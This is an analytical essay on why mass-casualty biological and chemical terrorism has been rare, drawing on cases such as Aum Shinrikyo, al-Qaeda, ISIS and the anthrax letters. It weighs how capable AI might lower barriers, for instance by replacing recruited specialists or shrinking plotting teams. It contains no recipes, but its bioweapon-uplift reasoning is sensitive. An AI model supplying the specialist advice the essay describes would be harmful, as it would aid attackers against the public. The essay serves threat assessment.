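Olvera reports that Montague and Sharkey disagreed mainly about how hard it is to turn a genome into a working virus, and about whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory at night. Most of the gap between their estimates comes from the second disagreement, which is about secrecy and opportunity, and comparatively little comes from the first, which is about skill. If Montague accepted Sharkey's figure of a third for the know-how, Montague's estimate would rise only to about 130 to 230. If Montague instead dropped the requirement for long, unsupervised access, it would rise to between 4,000 and 7,000, close to Sharkey's.

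Better instruction doesn't help a person who knows how to make a virus but can't be alone in a laboratory. Montague's figure is also probably too low on its own assumptions, because multiplying the shares treats them as unrelated, and people who know how to do this work are much more likely than other biologists to have a laboratory equipped for it.

Righetti's baseline estimate, without advanced AI, is much higher, at 89,000 people, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000. It includes people who aren't biologists. Righetti assumes that 20% of 150,000 PhDs with laboratory training in biology could make a virus, along with 1% of 20 million people with science or engineering degrees and 0.1% of 200 million others. That gives 30,000 PhDs and 200,000 people from each of the other two groups, before Righetti adjusts for other obstacles. The total therefore depends mostly on two very small percentages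 that nobody has measured. The congressional testimony that Karnofsky cites put the number at about 30,000, between Sharkey's figure for universities and Righetti's.

What we can infer about motivation from the absence of attacks depends on which estimate is used. Suppose one capable person in 1,000 would carry out an attack if they thought it would work. Sharkey's numbers would then imply six to ten such people in American universities, and their failure to act over decades would need some explanation. There would most likely be none on Montague's numbers, so the absence of attacks would be almost no evidence of how many people want to carry one out. Someone who thinks very few people are capable should therefore be less sure how many are willing.

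### People who never tried

Technical failure can explain the absence of an attack only if somebody attempted one. Rosenau wrote in 2001 that Aum was the only group to have tried to acquire and use biological agents to kill on a large scale. Carus's broader search found only four confirmed terrorist cases in a century in which mass murder was among the aims. Even if all those plots had succeeded, mass-casualty biological terrorism would still have been extremely rare. Some attempts will have gone unnoticed, as Aum's did for years, but technical failure could account for most of the rarity only if there were a great many of them.

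Difficulty could still explain the rarity by stopping people from starting. The specialists Olvera interviewed say that biological weapons are rare partly because they are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons, which an attacker can't aim or time. They think that people who want to do harm usually choose bombs, guns, chemical weapons or cyberattacks because these are cheaper, faster and more predictable. Easier methods of making a virus would tempt a man who builds a bomb because a virus seems too difficult (a low $p$ or a high $C$), but not one who builds a bomb because a virus would also infect his friends (a low $V$).

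Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 showed that a private group could make a nerve agent and kill people with it. If doubt that this was possible had been holding back many other groups, attacks should have become more common afterward. Recorded CBRN attacks have instead become less common since about 2000, which is rough evidence against that explanation. But better policing may explain some of the decline, and potential imitators may have thought thirteen deaths a poor result for years of work and many millions of dollars.

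The people who do try are also an unusual sample. Aum went ahead partly because it had no idea how hard the work would be. People who understand the difficulties are more likely to stay out, so the overconfident are overrepresented among those who try, and attempts fail more often than they would if better-informed people made them. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* identifies only one successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen, the anthrax letters of 2001. Investigators concluded that the sender was a researcher who had taken the anthrax from the American laboratory where he worked, without the support of a cult or a $30 million factory.

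## How do organisations encourage or stop such projects?

Although one man apparently sent the anthrax letters, a group usually has advantages over an individual, because it can pool money, divide the labour and replace people who give up. But its leaders have to want the project, everyone who works on it has to keep quiet, and its supporters have to tolerate the result.

In *Jihadists’ Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Dass treats such a project as a series of steps. Leaders must decide to use the weapon, the group must get the materials, and its members must have the skill to make and deliver it. Failure at any step ends the project. A lone actor doesn't need leaders' approval but still needs the materials and the skill.

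Leaders often have good reasons to refuse such projects. Soon after the anthrax letters, Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, described some of them in RUSI's *Reassessing the Threat of Bio-Terrorism*. Groups with political aims, such as the Provisional IRA, try to put pressure on governments without alienating their supporters or provoking massive repression. Indiscriminate killing could also divide the group, and members who object may defect or inform. According to Tucker, most of the domestic groups that had sought unconventional weapons were infiltrated by police or betrayed by defectors before they could carry out a successful attack. Groups with a clear hierarchy ran the greatest risk, so some split into loosely connected cells.

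A simple calculation shows why size makes secrecy harder. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a chance $q$ of exposing it in any year, whether by informing, boasting or carelessness. If these chances are independent, $n$ people keep the secret for $t$ years with probability

$$(1-q)^{nt}$$

If each person's yearly chance $q$ of exposing the project is 5% (an invented figure), ten people have a 21% chance of keeping a three-year project secret, while one person has an 86% chance. Real leaks aren't independent, since one arrest often leads to others, but a larger group still has more ways to be caught.

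The least restrained groups also tend to be poorly resourced. According to an essay published by E-International Relations, John Stone argued in 2009 that groups bent on this kind of attack would probably be small and poor, because their goals attract little local support and put off strategically minded recruits. Aum, which was very wealthy, was an exception.

### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's interest in these weapons goes back to 1993 or 1994, when it tried to buy uranium in Sudan for $1.5 million. Dass says the outcome of the deal is unknown, while *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) says a test found the uranium genuine. Either way, the nuclear effort never got beyond trying to buy material. Aimen Dean, a member of the weapons programme who became a British agent, said al-Qaeda spread rumours that it owned nuclear warheads to mislead the Americans.

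Al-Qaeda's work on anthrax and poisons was small in scale. Ayman al-Zawahiri, a doctor who merged his Egyptian group with al-Qaeda in 1998, made unconventional weapons a higher priority and took personal charge of an anthrax project. Its first scientist, the Pakistani microbiologist Rauf Ahmed, visited laboratories and conferences abroad but could not get a dangerous strain. Zawahiri then turned to Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian army officer with a degree in biochemistry, who worked in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001. Dass says Sufaat had no dangerous strain by then either. Sufaat later tried to restart the project in Indonesia and asked for help from a fellow militant's relative, who worked at a microbiology institute, but the relative refused. A separate project on crude poisons had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its best-known camp trained four or five people at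 a time.

Al-Qaeda's leaders disagreed about whether such projects were worthwhile. Abu Khabab, the chemical engineer who led the poisons work, called nuclear and biological weapons a waste of time. Osama bin Laden wanted to own them, but the journalist Peter Bergen, quoted by Dass, says that bin Laden was wary of using them because of how it would look to ordinary Muslims. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 9/11 attacks, told an interviewer that al-Qaeda had considered attacking nuclear facilities but feared that the consequences would get out of control. When an American recruit, José Padilla, proposed a radiological bomb, Mohammed rejected the idea as "a little too complicated". In the decision rule's terms, bin Laden worried about the payoff $V$, while Mohammed seems to have doubted the chance of success $p$.

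The best-known refusal concerns a plan to release poison gas on the New York subway in 2003. Dass attributes the plan to the head of al-Qaeda's Saudi branch, while Mowatt-Larssen, in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, attributes it to a cell from Bahrain. Both report that Zawahiri called it off because he wanted "something better". Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's investigation of al-Qaeda's weapons work after 9/11, thinks a relatively easy attack would not have achieved what the leaders wanted. However, Dass reports that the leadership funded and approved a plan to use the same kind of device in Bahrain in 2004, which the Bahraini authorities stopped with American help.

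Analysts disagree about why al-Qaeda never managed a large attack with these weapons. Dass mainly blames a lack of skill and materials. Harmouch, who runs a security consultancy, credits American and allied counterterrorism, and says that al-Qaeda did not lack intent "or even technical capability". Yet Harmouch accepts that the anthrax project had not produced a usable weapon before the invasion. Military pressure after 2001 also can't explain the lack of results in earlier years, when the group had a safe haven in Afghanistan. Mowatt-Larssen considers disruption a likely explanation, but also suggests that al-Qaeda would not settle for anything smaller than 9/11. In 2010, he had little doubt that the group could already have carried out small attacks with crude materials if its leaders had been interested.

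If Mowatt-Larssen is right, al-Qaeda's leaders didn't want crude poisons, so making these easier to produce would have changed little for them. It could have made a great difference if a weapon capable of an attack on the scale of 9/11 had become easier to produce.

Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda still intends to acquire such weapons. In a book that the group published in 2022, its late deputy leader Abu Muhammad al-Masri urged jihadist groups to fund weapons research and place skilled young people in leading universities. In a 2023 book, Saif al-Adel, now al-Qaeda's de facto leader, called possessing such weapons essential for deterrence and said their use would depend on what the enemy did. These books are good evidence that senior figures want to own the weapons, but weaker evidence of a working programme, because boasting is easy and al-Qaeda has apparently bluffed before. Al-Masri claimed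 that the group already had many qualified people, but his plan to train more suggests he thought it needed more.

### The Islamic State

The Islamic State got much further with chemical weapons, mainly because it captured Mosul in June 2014. There it seized the university's laboratories, equipment and chemicals, and took over the city's government employees. One of them, the geologist Suleiman al-Afari, agreed to supervise the production of chemical weapons because he was afraid of losing his job. "They had become the government and we now worked for them," Dass quotes him as saying. Aum and al-Qaeda had to find believers with the right training, or strangers they could trust, but the Islamic State could give orders to its staff.

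ISIL could also build on earlier experience with chemical weapons. Its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, had trained with Abu Khabab in Afghanistan, and its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, used stolen chlorine in bombs in 2006 and 2007. One of the men who ran the programme after 2014 had worked on chemical weapons for Saddam Hussein. Investigators quoted in UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use* describe the programme as the result of nearly two decades of experimentation. Others who worked on the programme came from abroad, according to Global Issues' *‘Turning point’ reached for survivors of ISIL crimes in Iraq* (2021), which describes small teams of qualified experts.

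UNITAD, the UN team that investigated the group's crimes in Iraq, describes the results in *ISIL (Da’esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*. The group developed at least eight toxic substances and turned two of them into weapons. In March 2016 it fired at least 27 rockets containing sulphur mustard, a blistering agent, at the town of Taza Khurmatu. Two children died and thousands of people sought treatment. UNITAD thinks the group may have made at least 12 other chemical attacks in Iraq, while Dass counts 48 there and 28 in Syria. UNITAD's count may be lower because criminal investigations have stricter standards. Dass still judges that the weapons were of low quality and had little physical effect on the group's opponents.

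The group probably concentrated on chemicals because they were easier to get and use than germs or nuclear material, its experts already knew about them, and they suited a war for territory. Al-Afari said that the aim was to create horror and damage the morale of enemy troops, which a weapon can do without killing many people. A contagious disease would have been a poor choice for an army trying to govern the cities it fought in. The group did show some interest in biology, though. Dass found no evidence of a biological programme, but UNITAD lists two biological toxins among the eight substances and says that members at least explored developing anthrax.

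The leadership's role is also disputed. The group advertised its drones but said little about its chemical weapons, and Dass takes this as a sign that its leaders may not have fully supported the chemical programme. UNITAD found that the highest leaders authorised the use of chemical weapons and paid rewards to the forces that used them. UNITAD's finding is more direct evidence, and the group may have kept quiet to protect its public image. The programme ended after the group lost Mosul in 2017.

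The Islamic State also advised plotters abroad by text message. A controller in Syria guided the Sydney cell of 2017 in its chemical plan, and the man German police arrested in Cologne in 2018 had received advice about ricin from one contact and about explosives from another. These men could consult an expert without travelling or joining a large organisation, but police still stopped both plots.

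### Which groups pursue these weapons?

Case studies of Aum or al-Qaeda can make whatever was unusual about the group look like a cause. Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012), in *Connections Can Be Toxic*, used public data on terrorist organisations around the world to test which characteristics were associated with pursuing CBRN weapons. Organisations with many alliances were more likely to pursue them, as were those based in authoritarian countries with strong links to the world economy. Larger organisations were also more likely to do so and inexperienced ones less likely, according to START's *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key to forecasting*. Contrary to earlier case studies, religious ideology had no statistically significant effect.

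The results on size and experience fit the idea that groups start such projects when they have the means. They don't show whether large groups try because they are more capable, more confident or more ambitious. Large groups also attract more attention from journalists and intelligence agencies, so researchers are more likely to hear about their projects. The result on religion is only weak evidence that religion doesn't matter, because so few organisations pursue these weapons that a study could easily miss a real effect.

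*Breaking taboos* extended this work by following 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012. Groups that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use CBRN weapons. A willingness to violate widely shared norms could explain both, which would make those norms an important reason other groups hold back. But with so few CBRN cases, one or two groups could account for much of the correlation.

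A research brief from START suggests that deadly, well-connected groups in wealthy countries were the most likely to pursue such a weapon, but that these characteristics did not necessarily predict whether a group acquired one.

### Lone actors and small cells

*An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) compared formal organisations with individuals and independent cells, using 458 CBRN events from 1990 to 2011. Individuals and cells were responsible for 14% of the events. START reports that 51% of the events involving individuals and cells ended in an attack, compared with 42% of those involving formal organisations.

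This is weak evidence that lone actors are more effective. Fourteen per cent of 458 is about 64 events, so the higher rate amounts to only about six more attacks than a rate of 42% would have produced, a difference that chance could easily explain. In Righetti's later figures, which cover only people acting alone, the rate was 26%. Individuals who give up are also less likely than groups to leave a trace, which makes individuals look more successful than they are.

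Ackerman and Pinson also found that lone actors and cells mostly fit their ambitions to their abilities. Choosing easier projects could by itself raise the share who reach an attack. If people choose a modest poison because they think it is all they can manage, then AI that makes them more able, or more confident, could lead them to choose something worse. Greater ability would make much less difference to people who choose it because they only want to harm an ex-partner or a boss.

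Individuals and cells often had personal motives, and only 14–18% had religious ones. Organisations with a religious ideology were responsible for 56% of the events involving formal groups. This is consistent with the 2012 finding on religion, because that study compared organisations rather than events, and a few very active religious groups, such as Aum, can account for a large share of events.

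*Gauging the Threat* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2013) suggested that the more serious CBRN events may have peaked in the late 1990s, but that lone actors could become the biggest threat as technology made the agents easier to acquire.

### Why money was not enough for states

Governments can spend far more than any terrorist group, yet their biological weapons programmes have tended to disappoint them. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues from the history of these programmes that collecting the right information and experts does not guarantee a weapon, because the results also depend on how managers organise the work and whether the people doing it can learn from each other.

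In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives examples from her conversations with former weapons scientists. When the Soviet Union opened a new virus laboratory in the 1970s, it staffed it with leading civilian virologists and had experienced weapons scientists train them. The virologists still needed about five years to learn the work. American scientists, who had nobody to train them, told her they had needed about two decades. Much of this knowledge belonged to teams rather than to individual members, so breaking up a team could destroy the knowledge.

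Secrecy makes such learning harder. A programme that has to hide keeps its staff in separate groups, so someone with a problem may not know that a colleague has already solved it. Secrecy also leads programmes to favour loyalty over competence. Iraq replaced capable scientists with people the government trusted, and South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. Staff who know they lack the skills for their work may then use secrecy to hide their failures.

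Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book on bioweapons programmes estimates that the Soviet Union spent $35 billion on its programme, and that Iraq spent over $80 million in the last five years of its own and ended up with ineffective bombs. Her account is convincing evidence that money isn't enough, but not that it matters little. A review of the book in an International Security Studies Forum roundtable describes rigid planning and even faked results in the Soviet programme. It also notes that the Soviet Union made hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, which suggests that a badly run programme could still produce a vast arsenal if it had enough money and decades to spend it.

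She argues that the same problems affect terrorist groups, and Aum fits her argument well. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, likewise blame fantasy, ideology and capricious leadership for Aum's engineering failures. Al-Qaeda's anthrax project was also highly compartmentalised, and it changed scientists after about a year. But the project was so small and short that almost any explanation of its failure would fit.

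The Islamic State fits the theory less well. Several heads of its chemical programme died or were captured, yet it produced sulphur mustard. It may have coped because it controlled its territory and had less need to hide from its neighbours, which would support the argument about secrecy. Or chemistry may depend less on an experienced team than biology does.

A person working alone avoids an organisation's internal restrictions on sharing information and its incompetent managers, but has no colleagues to learn from. A former Soviet scientist at first told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that a terrorist could easily make an anthrax weapon. When she asked him to describe each stage, he kept adding kinds of expertise, decided that it would take a team, and concluded that it was not so simple. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters case is a partial exception, since his employer's laboratory gave him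 the benefits of an organisation without his having to ask for permission.

### Which of these limits could AI loosen?

The groups in these cases did not have capable AI, so we can only infer what it would change. The clearest possibility is that a group would need to recruit fewer specialists. Sufaat's contact in Indonesia refused to help, and Aum could not hire the Russian engineer it wanted. Approaching a specialist also gives an outsider the chance to go to the police. An AI model that could and would give the same advice would reduce both the difficulty and the risk.

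Smaller teams would also leak less. In the earlier example, cutting the team from ten people to three raises the chance of keeping a three-year project secret from 21% to 63%. If AI also shortened the work to one year, the chance would be 86%. But plotters who consult a commercial chatbot leave a record with the company that runs it, so they may lose part of this advantage.

AI might help less with bad management. Scientists kept in separate teams could all consult the same model, but it would not have their colleagues' findings unless somebody entered them. Aum's leaders ignored good advice from their own specialists, and might have ignored a model's too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI can replace a team, because new tools create new problems and the user needs enough expertise to recognise them. Her comments predate today's much more capable models, which may be better at finding faults.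 Someone would still have to get the materials, find premises and do the laboratory work.

AI's effect on a leader's objection would depend on the reason for it. Mohammed turned Padilla down because the plan seemed too complicated, and a convincing AI tutor might have changed his mind. Bin Laden was concerned about Muslim opinion, which better instructions would not have addressed. Zawahiri reportedly rejected the subway attack because it was not good enough, and AI would have mattered to him only if it had made a larger attack seem possible.

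AI could also weaken leaders' control over their followers. A cell that depends on its organisation for experts has a practical reason to obey it, and that reason would be weaker if the cell could get the expertise from AI. The people behind the New York plot asked Zawahiri for permission and accepted his refusal, but a cell that had never needed al-Qaeda's help might not have asked.

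## What would an attacker gain from mass death, and who would want it?

Bin Laden worried about how ordinary Muslims would see a nuclear or biological attack, and most violent groups have similar reasons to doubt that mass death would help them. If an attacker expects to gain nothing from a successful attack, $V$ in the decision rule is zero or negative, and better skills do not make the attack worthwhile.

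Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, gave the best-known version of this argument. According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), he told a meeting at Los Alamos in 1975 that terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975), he argued that nuclear terrorism would appeal to attackers mainly because almost anything linked to the word "nuclear" would cause enormous fear and publicity. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976), he added that mass casualties could alienate the population, and that small incidents and hoaxes were more likely than a nuclear explosion.

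An attacker who wants attention can get it with little effort. Roll Call's *‘Suspicious substances’ target senators on anniversary of attack* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the FBI was investigating letters sent to officials across the United States, including letters to senators that contained "suspicious substances". Letters like these can make national news even if they contain nothing dangerous.

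### Poor weapons for most purposes

A group that wants many deaths usually wants them at a particular time and place. The specialists Olvera interviewed say that attackers could not control when or where a virus kills, and that they would struggle to protect their own people, because a vaccination programme is hard to hide and would reveal the plan. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* adds that living organisms evolve and react to handling, so their behaviour is unpredictable at every stage. It also notes that no deliberate use of disease has had a major impact on a conflict.

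Armies and insurgents have harmed themselves with chemical and biological weapons. *Low-Tech Terrorism* (Hoffman, 2014) describes a Japanese biological attack in China in 1942 in which 10,000 Japanese soldiers fell ill and nearly 2,000 died. In 1990 the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group, released chlorine at a Sri Lankan army base, but the wind blew it back into their own lines and they had to abandon the attack.

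Claiming credit is also difficult. A bombing is obvious, but an outbreak may look natural, and nobody outside Aum noticed its releases in 1990. An attacker would have to convince people that he caused the epidemic, and if he succeeded, they would blame him for every death, including those among his supporters.

Hoffman thinks terrorists prefer the modest but dependable results of weapons they know. He quotes Jenkins's 1985 remark that they "appear to be more imitative than innovative". When they do innovate, they tend to adapt something familiar, as al-Qaeda did when it used hijacked airliners as missiles on 9/11. Those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, so even someone who wants thousands of deaths doesn't necessarily need a CBRN weapon.

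Hoffman's explanation doesn't separate a low benefit from a low chance of success. An outside observer can't tell a group that fears killing its own supporters from one that expects the project to fail, because both keep using bombs.

Olvera's specialists doubt that AI has yet changed the choice of weapon much. It can help with planning and coordination, but that help also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier. Even so, the same help can make the harder project the better choice. In the earlier example, the burglar gave himself a 30% chance with the safe and expected it to bring him $3,000 after $3,000 in costs, so he preferred a van that would bring him $4,000. Suppose the $4,000 is what remains after $200 in costs. If a chatbot halves the costs of both jobs, the safe becomes worth $4,500 and the van $4,100, and he switches to the safe. The harder project gains more because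 it had higher costs to cut. Whether this would happen with a biological weapon depends on how much of the project is planning and study, which a chatbot can reduce, and how much is premises, materials and months of laboratory work.

Technology could also increase what an attacker would gain from mass death. Olvera mentions pathogens that would harm only people of a certain ancestry or sex. Nobody knows whether these are feasible, but they would remove a main reason for restraint, the danger to the attacker's own side.

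### Why Jenkins revised his view

Jenkins later changed his best-known claim, concluding in *The New Age of Terrorism* that many terrorists now "want a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". He recounts that the worst attacks killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands on 9/11. Terrorists had once held back partly because of their own morality and partly because they feared division, loss of support and police crackdowns. These restraints weakened as conflicts dragged on and the more squeamish members left. Attackers also needed more deaths to make headlines, and ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism replaced political programmes.

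According to Miller in *Catastrophe Update*, Bruce Hoffman, who had worked with Jenkins at RAND, had already challenged the original claim in the 1990s. Hoffman thought religious terrorists in particular wanted more deaths.

The revision doesn't imply that terrorists want CBRN weapons. Jenkins also observed that they had not done many of the things experts feared in the 1970s, and that some still did less damage than they could. Even jihadists who seemed ready to kill millions argued about whether Muslim deaths were acceptable. He thought part of the fear came from the method analysts adopted after 9/11, which was to start from a weakness in society and imagine a terrorist who would exploit it. That can make almost any disaster seem likely. When analysts instead play the terrorists and have to plan the operation, some attacks look less attractive or more difficult. Jenkins suspected that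 real groups also consider many methods and then return to familiar ones.

In *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016), Jenkins still argued that people exaggerated the danger of nuclear terrorism, while John Lauder, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, argued that the danger was growing.

### Skilled people who do not attack

If mass death is worth little to almost everyone, people who could cause it should almost never try. The best argument that motivation is scarce is that the record fits this prediction. American universities now award nearly 10,000 biology PhDs a year. Even at three quarters of that rate, they would have produced almost 190,000 since the anthrax letters of 2001, yet, as Transformer points out, no biological attack in the country since then has been deadlier.

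The argument is weaker than the number of PhDs makes it seem. Many biologists have never worked with a dangerous organism, and estimates of how many Americans could make a virus from its genome range from 40 to tens of thousands. People who complete years of study also tend to be patient and have a career to lose.

Airline pilots are a useful comparison because, like biologists, they have long training and good careers, and they clearly could kill hundreds of people. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew his aircraft into a mountain, killing himself and 149 others. Other pilots have also crashed deliberately, though this is extremely rare. Some people with good careers who have passed professional screening are evidently still willing to kill on this scale. But the co-pilot needed only a few minutes alone and could be almost certain of the result, whereas a biologist would need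 months of secret work that might produce nothing. The effort required and doubt about success may therefore explain some of biologists' restraint.

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worry more about trained people than about novices, because they think AI would help a disgruntled virologist more than a random angry person. If they are right, the people AI would help most are trained biologists, whose good record is reassuring.

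### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. At least 22 people became infected, and five died. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases, sent the letters and acted alone. Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained. They ruled out the other people with access to it and found that he had worked suspicious hours in the laboratory just before each mailing.

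Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*, his lawyer said there was no evidence against him, and Rush Holt, the congressman for the area where the letters were posted, doubted that the FBI's case would stand up in court. The FBI had spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, before the genetic evidence cleared him. A 2011 review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from.

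But a panel of psychiatrists who studied Ivins's medical records and the FBI's files found the case against him persuasive. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) suggests this review may be the closest substitute for a trial, though nobody defended him before the panel. He probably did it, but the evidence doesn't prove it.

The Department of Justice linked Ivins's motive to his work. He had spent his 20-year career on the anthrax vaccine and feared that the government was phasing the programme out. After the attacks, according to the department, the programme "was suddenly rejuvenated". The department also says that he faced public criticism of his work and felt abandoned in his personal life. The psychiatrists' panel named revenge and redemption as his motives, according to Good Morning America. Ivins is dead and these motives are inferred, and The Washington Times (2008) warned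 that his motive would never be known for sure.

On the official account, Ivins gained from public alarm and didn't need many people to die. The letters fit this account, since two told the reader to take penicillin and the other two said they contained anthrax, which would be strange choices for someone trying to kill as many people as possible. Whoever wrote them also didn't want credit. The notes carried the date of 9/11 and praised Allah, and Mauroni (2026), who was a Pentagon analyst at the time, recalls in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* that many people suspected al-Qaeda. The case is therefore an exception to the rule that skilled people don't attack, but probably not to Jenkins's original claim about what attackers want.

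The Ivins case also counts against the idea that having a career deters skilled people from attacking. Ivins had a great deal to lose, and the fear of losing it may have driven him. The Department of Justice describes him as one of very few researchers in the country who could have made such pure spores. One attacker is a far larger share of that group than of all biologists. But this comparison exaggerates the danger, because we are looking at anthrax researchers only after one of them apparently attacked. Many other small groups of specialists have produced no known attacker.

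It is also not easy to spot such a person by type. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel thought Ivins's history of mental problems should have disqualified him from working with dangerous pathogens, but none of its members believed that a "bioterrorist profile" exists.

### People for whom mass death is the aim

A few people want as many people as possible to die, so the arguments about lost supporters and poor aim don't apply to them. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) examines the beliefs that could lead a group to seek the end of humanity or civilisation.

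Apocalyptic sects such as Aum Shinrikyo believe that a corrupt world must end before a better one can begin. Most wait for God or events to destroy it, so the danger comes from the few that think they must do it themselves.

Some radical environmentalists believe that humanity must disappear for the rest of nature to flourish. The manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front described humans as a "cancer", and a 1989 article in *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would kill only people.

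Strong negative utilitarianism is the view that reducing suffering matters more than anything else. Taken literally, it could make ending all life an act of kindness, an implication that the philosopher R. N. Smart described in 1958. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this view.

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, asks who would press a button that would destroy humanity if everyone on Earth had one. Someone who wanted extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else to die too. This rules out states and most political terrorists, including al-Qaeda, because they want to change the world and live in it. Torres concludes that fewer kinds of people would press the button than one might suspect.

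The largest group Torres identifies is people with private grievances, such as the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. Torres thinks they would plausibly have pressed the button. They built 99 improvised explosive devices, which is some evidence that people like them can have the patience for a long project. But their largest bombs failed, and they did most of the killing with guns.

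In the decision rule, the button sets $p$ to 1 and $C$ to almost nothing, so whether someone presses it depends only on $V$. It is therefore a good test of what people want but a poor guide to what they would work to achieve. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said that if he could kill millions by pressing a button, he would do it without hesitating, even if it meant sacrificing himself. He then lived to 87 as a writer and fisherman and, as far as anyone knows, did not try to kill anybody.

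Extinction is only one of several aims an attacker might have. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes it from killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation and starting an apocalyptic war. Someone with one of these other aims may hope to survive, and may be satisfied with a weapon that would kill far fewer people. RISE, a group that two college students formed in Chicago in the early 1970s, wanted to kill the rest of humanity and repopulate the Earth with its own members, so it needed a weapon that would leave the planet habitable.

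Recent violence from online communities often has no such programme. Steve Crimando, a threat assessment specialist quoted by ASIS, an association for security professionals, calls some of it "aspirational". The attackers hope their online peers will honour them as "saints" for mass violence. A higher death toll might bring more status, which could make a mass-casualty weapon attractive. But those peers have to know who was responsible, and a gunman can show them the same day. Someone who started an epidemic would have to wait, perhaps for months, and might never convince them that he caused it.

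### Could careful people come to want it?

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, thinks the historical record may miss the most dangerous people. Someone who believes the world would be better without humans, perhaps for the sake of animals or to end suffering, would see a smaller attack as cruelty with no benefit. Such people would not appear among past terrorists but might act once a small group could kill everyone. Kaufman also thinks these views are disproportionately common among serious, engineering-minded people who trust moral arguments, and that some of them could work in secret for years.

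The first part of this argument is sound. If $V$ is negative for every attack short of extinction, a person who would gladly cause extinction won't use weapons that can't cause it, so a century without such attempts is weak evidence of how many of these people exist. The claim about engineering-minded people has much less support, because Kaufman gives no figures. In 2018 Torres surveyed real people who wished for extinction, but the survey was qualitative and doesn't show how common they are.

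The same reasoning also gives these people a strong motive for caution. Suppose someone counts extinction as a gain of 10, and a plague that kills millions but leaves survivors as a loss of 1. If every failure led to such a plague, the attempt would be worthwhile only if

$$10p > 1 - p$$

which means a chance of complete success above one in eleven, even before counting the effort. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge it extremely unlikely that terrorists could destroy humanity in the near to medium term. A careful person who looked at the same evidence should put $p$ far below one in eleven and leave the project alone. This protection would weaken if extinction became easier to cause, as Kaufman expects, or if it merely came to seem easier.

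Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, shows that a capable and patient person can act on extreme beliefs. He had a doctorate in mathematics and wanted to destroy industrial civilisation. He worked alone and evaded the police for 17 years, making bombs that killed three people.

### From belief to years of work

Kallenborn and Ackerman think that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. It is hard to disagree, because even if only one person in a hundred million wanted this, there would be 80 of them.

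But most people who hold such beliefs never start a weapons project. Many who think humanity should end also think it is wrong to kill anyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, asks people to stop having children. Others turn to violence but choose familiar weapons. In 2025, a man with pro-extinction views bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California.

The number of people with a motive can also change. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, argues that AI is creating conditions for political violence whether or not attackers use it, because it disrupts jobs and institutions and because people harmed by an AI-assisted decision may find nobody to hold responsible. Olvera also thinks economic upheaval might leave more people disgruntled enough to take an interest in biological weapons. But someone who has lost a job to AI has more obvious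 targets than the general public, such as the companies that build it, so anger could grow without a similar increase in the wish for mass death.

Kallenborn and Ackerman are most reassured by the need for a group. A lone person might want extinction for almost any reason, including delusion or despair, but would find it much harder to bring about than a group would. A group's members must all accept the goal, and few ideologies can persuade several people to help end the world. RISE collapsed after some of its recruits went to the police. This protection would weaken if AI allowed one person to do the work of a team.

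## Do attackers try more often when they expect to succeed?

People who want to cause mass death may not try if they expect to fail. The decision rule implies that they will try more often as $p$, their estimate of their chance of success, rises. Some estimates of AI's danger include this effect. In Righetti's model, AI that can coach people through the laboratory work and the planning is assumed to double the share of people without a laboratory PhD who try to make a virus each year, but not to change the share among those with one. Attempts at mass-casualty attacks are too rare to test such assumptions directly, so most of the evidence comes from more common crimes.

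### Airline hijacking

Hijacking is the most useful case because there were hundreds of attempts and the chance of success changed sharply within a few years. Until the mid-1960s, there were never more than ten attempts worldwide in a year. There were 35 in 1968. Attempts on flights from American airports peaked at 39 in 1969 and fell to two in 1973.

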